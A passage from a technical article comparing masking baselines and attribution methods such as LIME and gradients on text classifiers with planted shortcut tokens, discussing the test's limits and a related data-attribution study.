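| Short film reviews | logit | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
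| Short film reviews | probability | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Long film reviews | logit | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Long film reviews | probability | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Toxic comments | logit | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Toxic comments | probability | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Each baseline performs best in some setting. Padding is best on short reviews and worst on long ones, and on toxic comments, whether [MASK] or zeros works better depends on which output the analyst explains. With logits, [MASK] was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations of data set and shortcut, so it is a reasonable default for classifiers like this one. However, it still found far fewer planted tokens than the length of the gradient did.

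For LIME, the unknown-word token usually worked better than [MASK], and deleting words was worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the classifier's training on the task included unknown-word tokens but not [MASK]. This fits the view that a replacement token works best when the model has been trained on it. LIME removes many words at once, so the poor result for deletion doesn't show that deleting a single word also works badly.

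All these figures come from a single training run per model, on English texts with two classes. The checks are also weaker for shortcuts that involve two tokens. Every text in the special test set contains both tokens, so a model that ignored the context token and read only "#0" or "#1" would be right every time. The training data include label tokens without the context token to discourage this, but the accuracy figures can't rule it out. A precision of 0.50, as for the LSTM's gradients, could therefore mean the method missed half of the shortcut or the model made little use of that half.

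### What the planted word leaves open

Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it gives a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human labels can't supply. We can use that ground truth to answer the engineer's question, but not every question about importance. Suppose a researcher always planted a second token next to "#1", and the classifier read only "#1". As with the feature and its copy, marginal removal would give all the credit to "#1", while conditional Shapley values would split it between the two tokens. The test would count the split as an error, because the researcher took one side of the dispute over unread features by defining "#1" alone as the correct answer.

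The existing shortcuts also don't cover the cases where the two removals disagree most. The planted tokens don't occur in ordinary language and appear at random positions, so a masked language model is unlikely to propose them. Input marginalization would replace "#1" with ordinary words and could give it a high score. Tests with these shortcuts would therefore miss the method's weakness with predictable words, such as "stepping" before "stone".

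Researchers have since built tests with known answers for a related problem in large language models, which is attributing what a model learned to its training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts absent from their earlier training, so a model can only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. It then tests whether attribution methods find those documents. The relevant signal was concentrated in a few tokens within them, and isolating it raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A similar design could work for the words of a prompt. A researcher could fine-tune a model so that one word determines its answer, then place that word in a fixed phrase whose other words predict it. Marginal and conditional removal would then give different scores for a word that the model is known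 to use.
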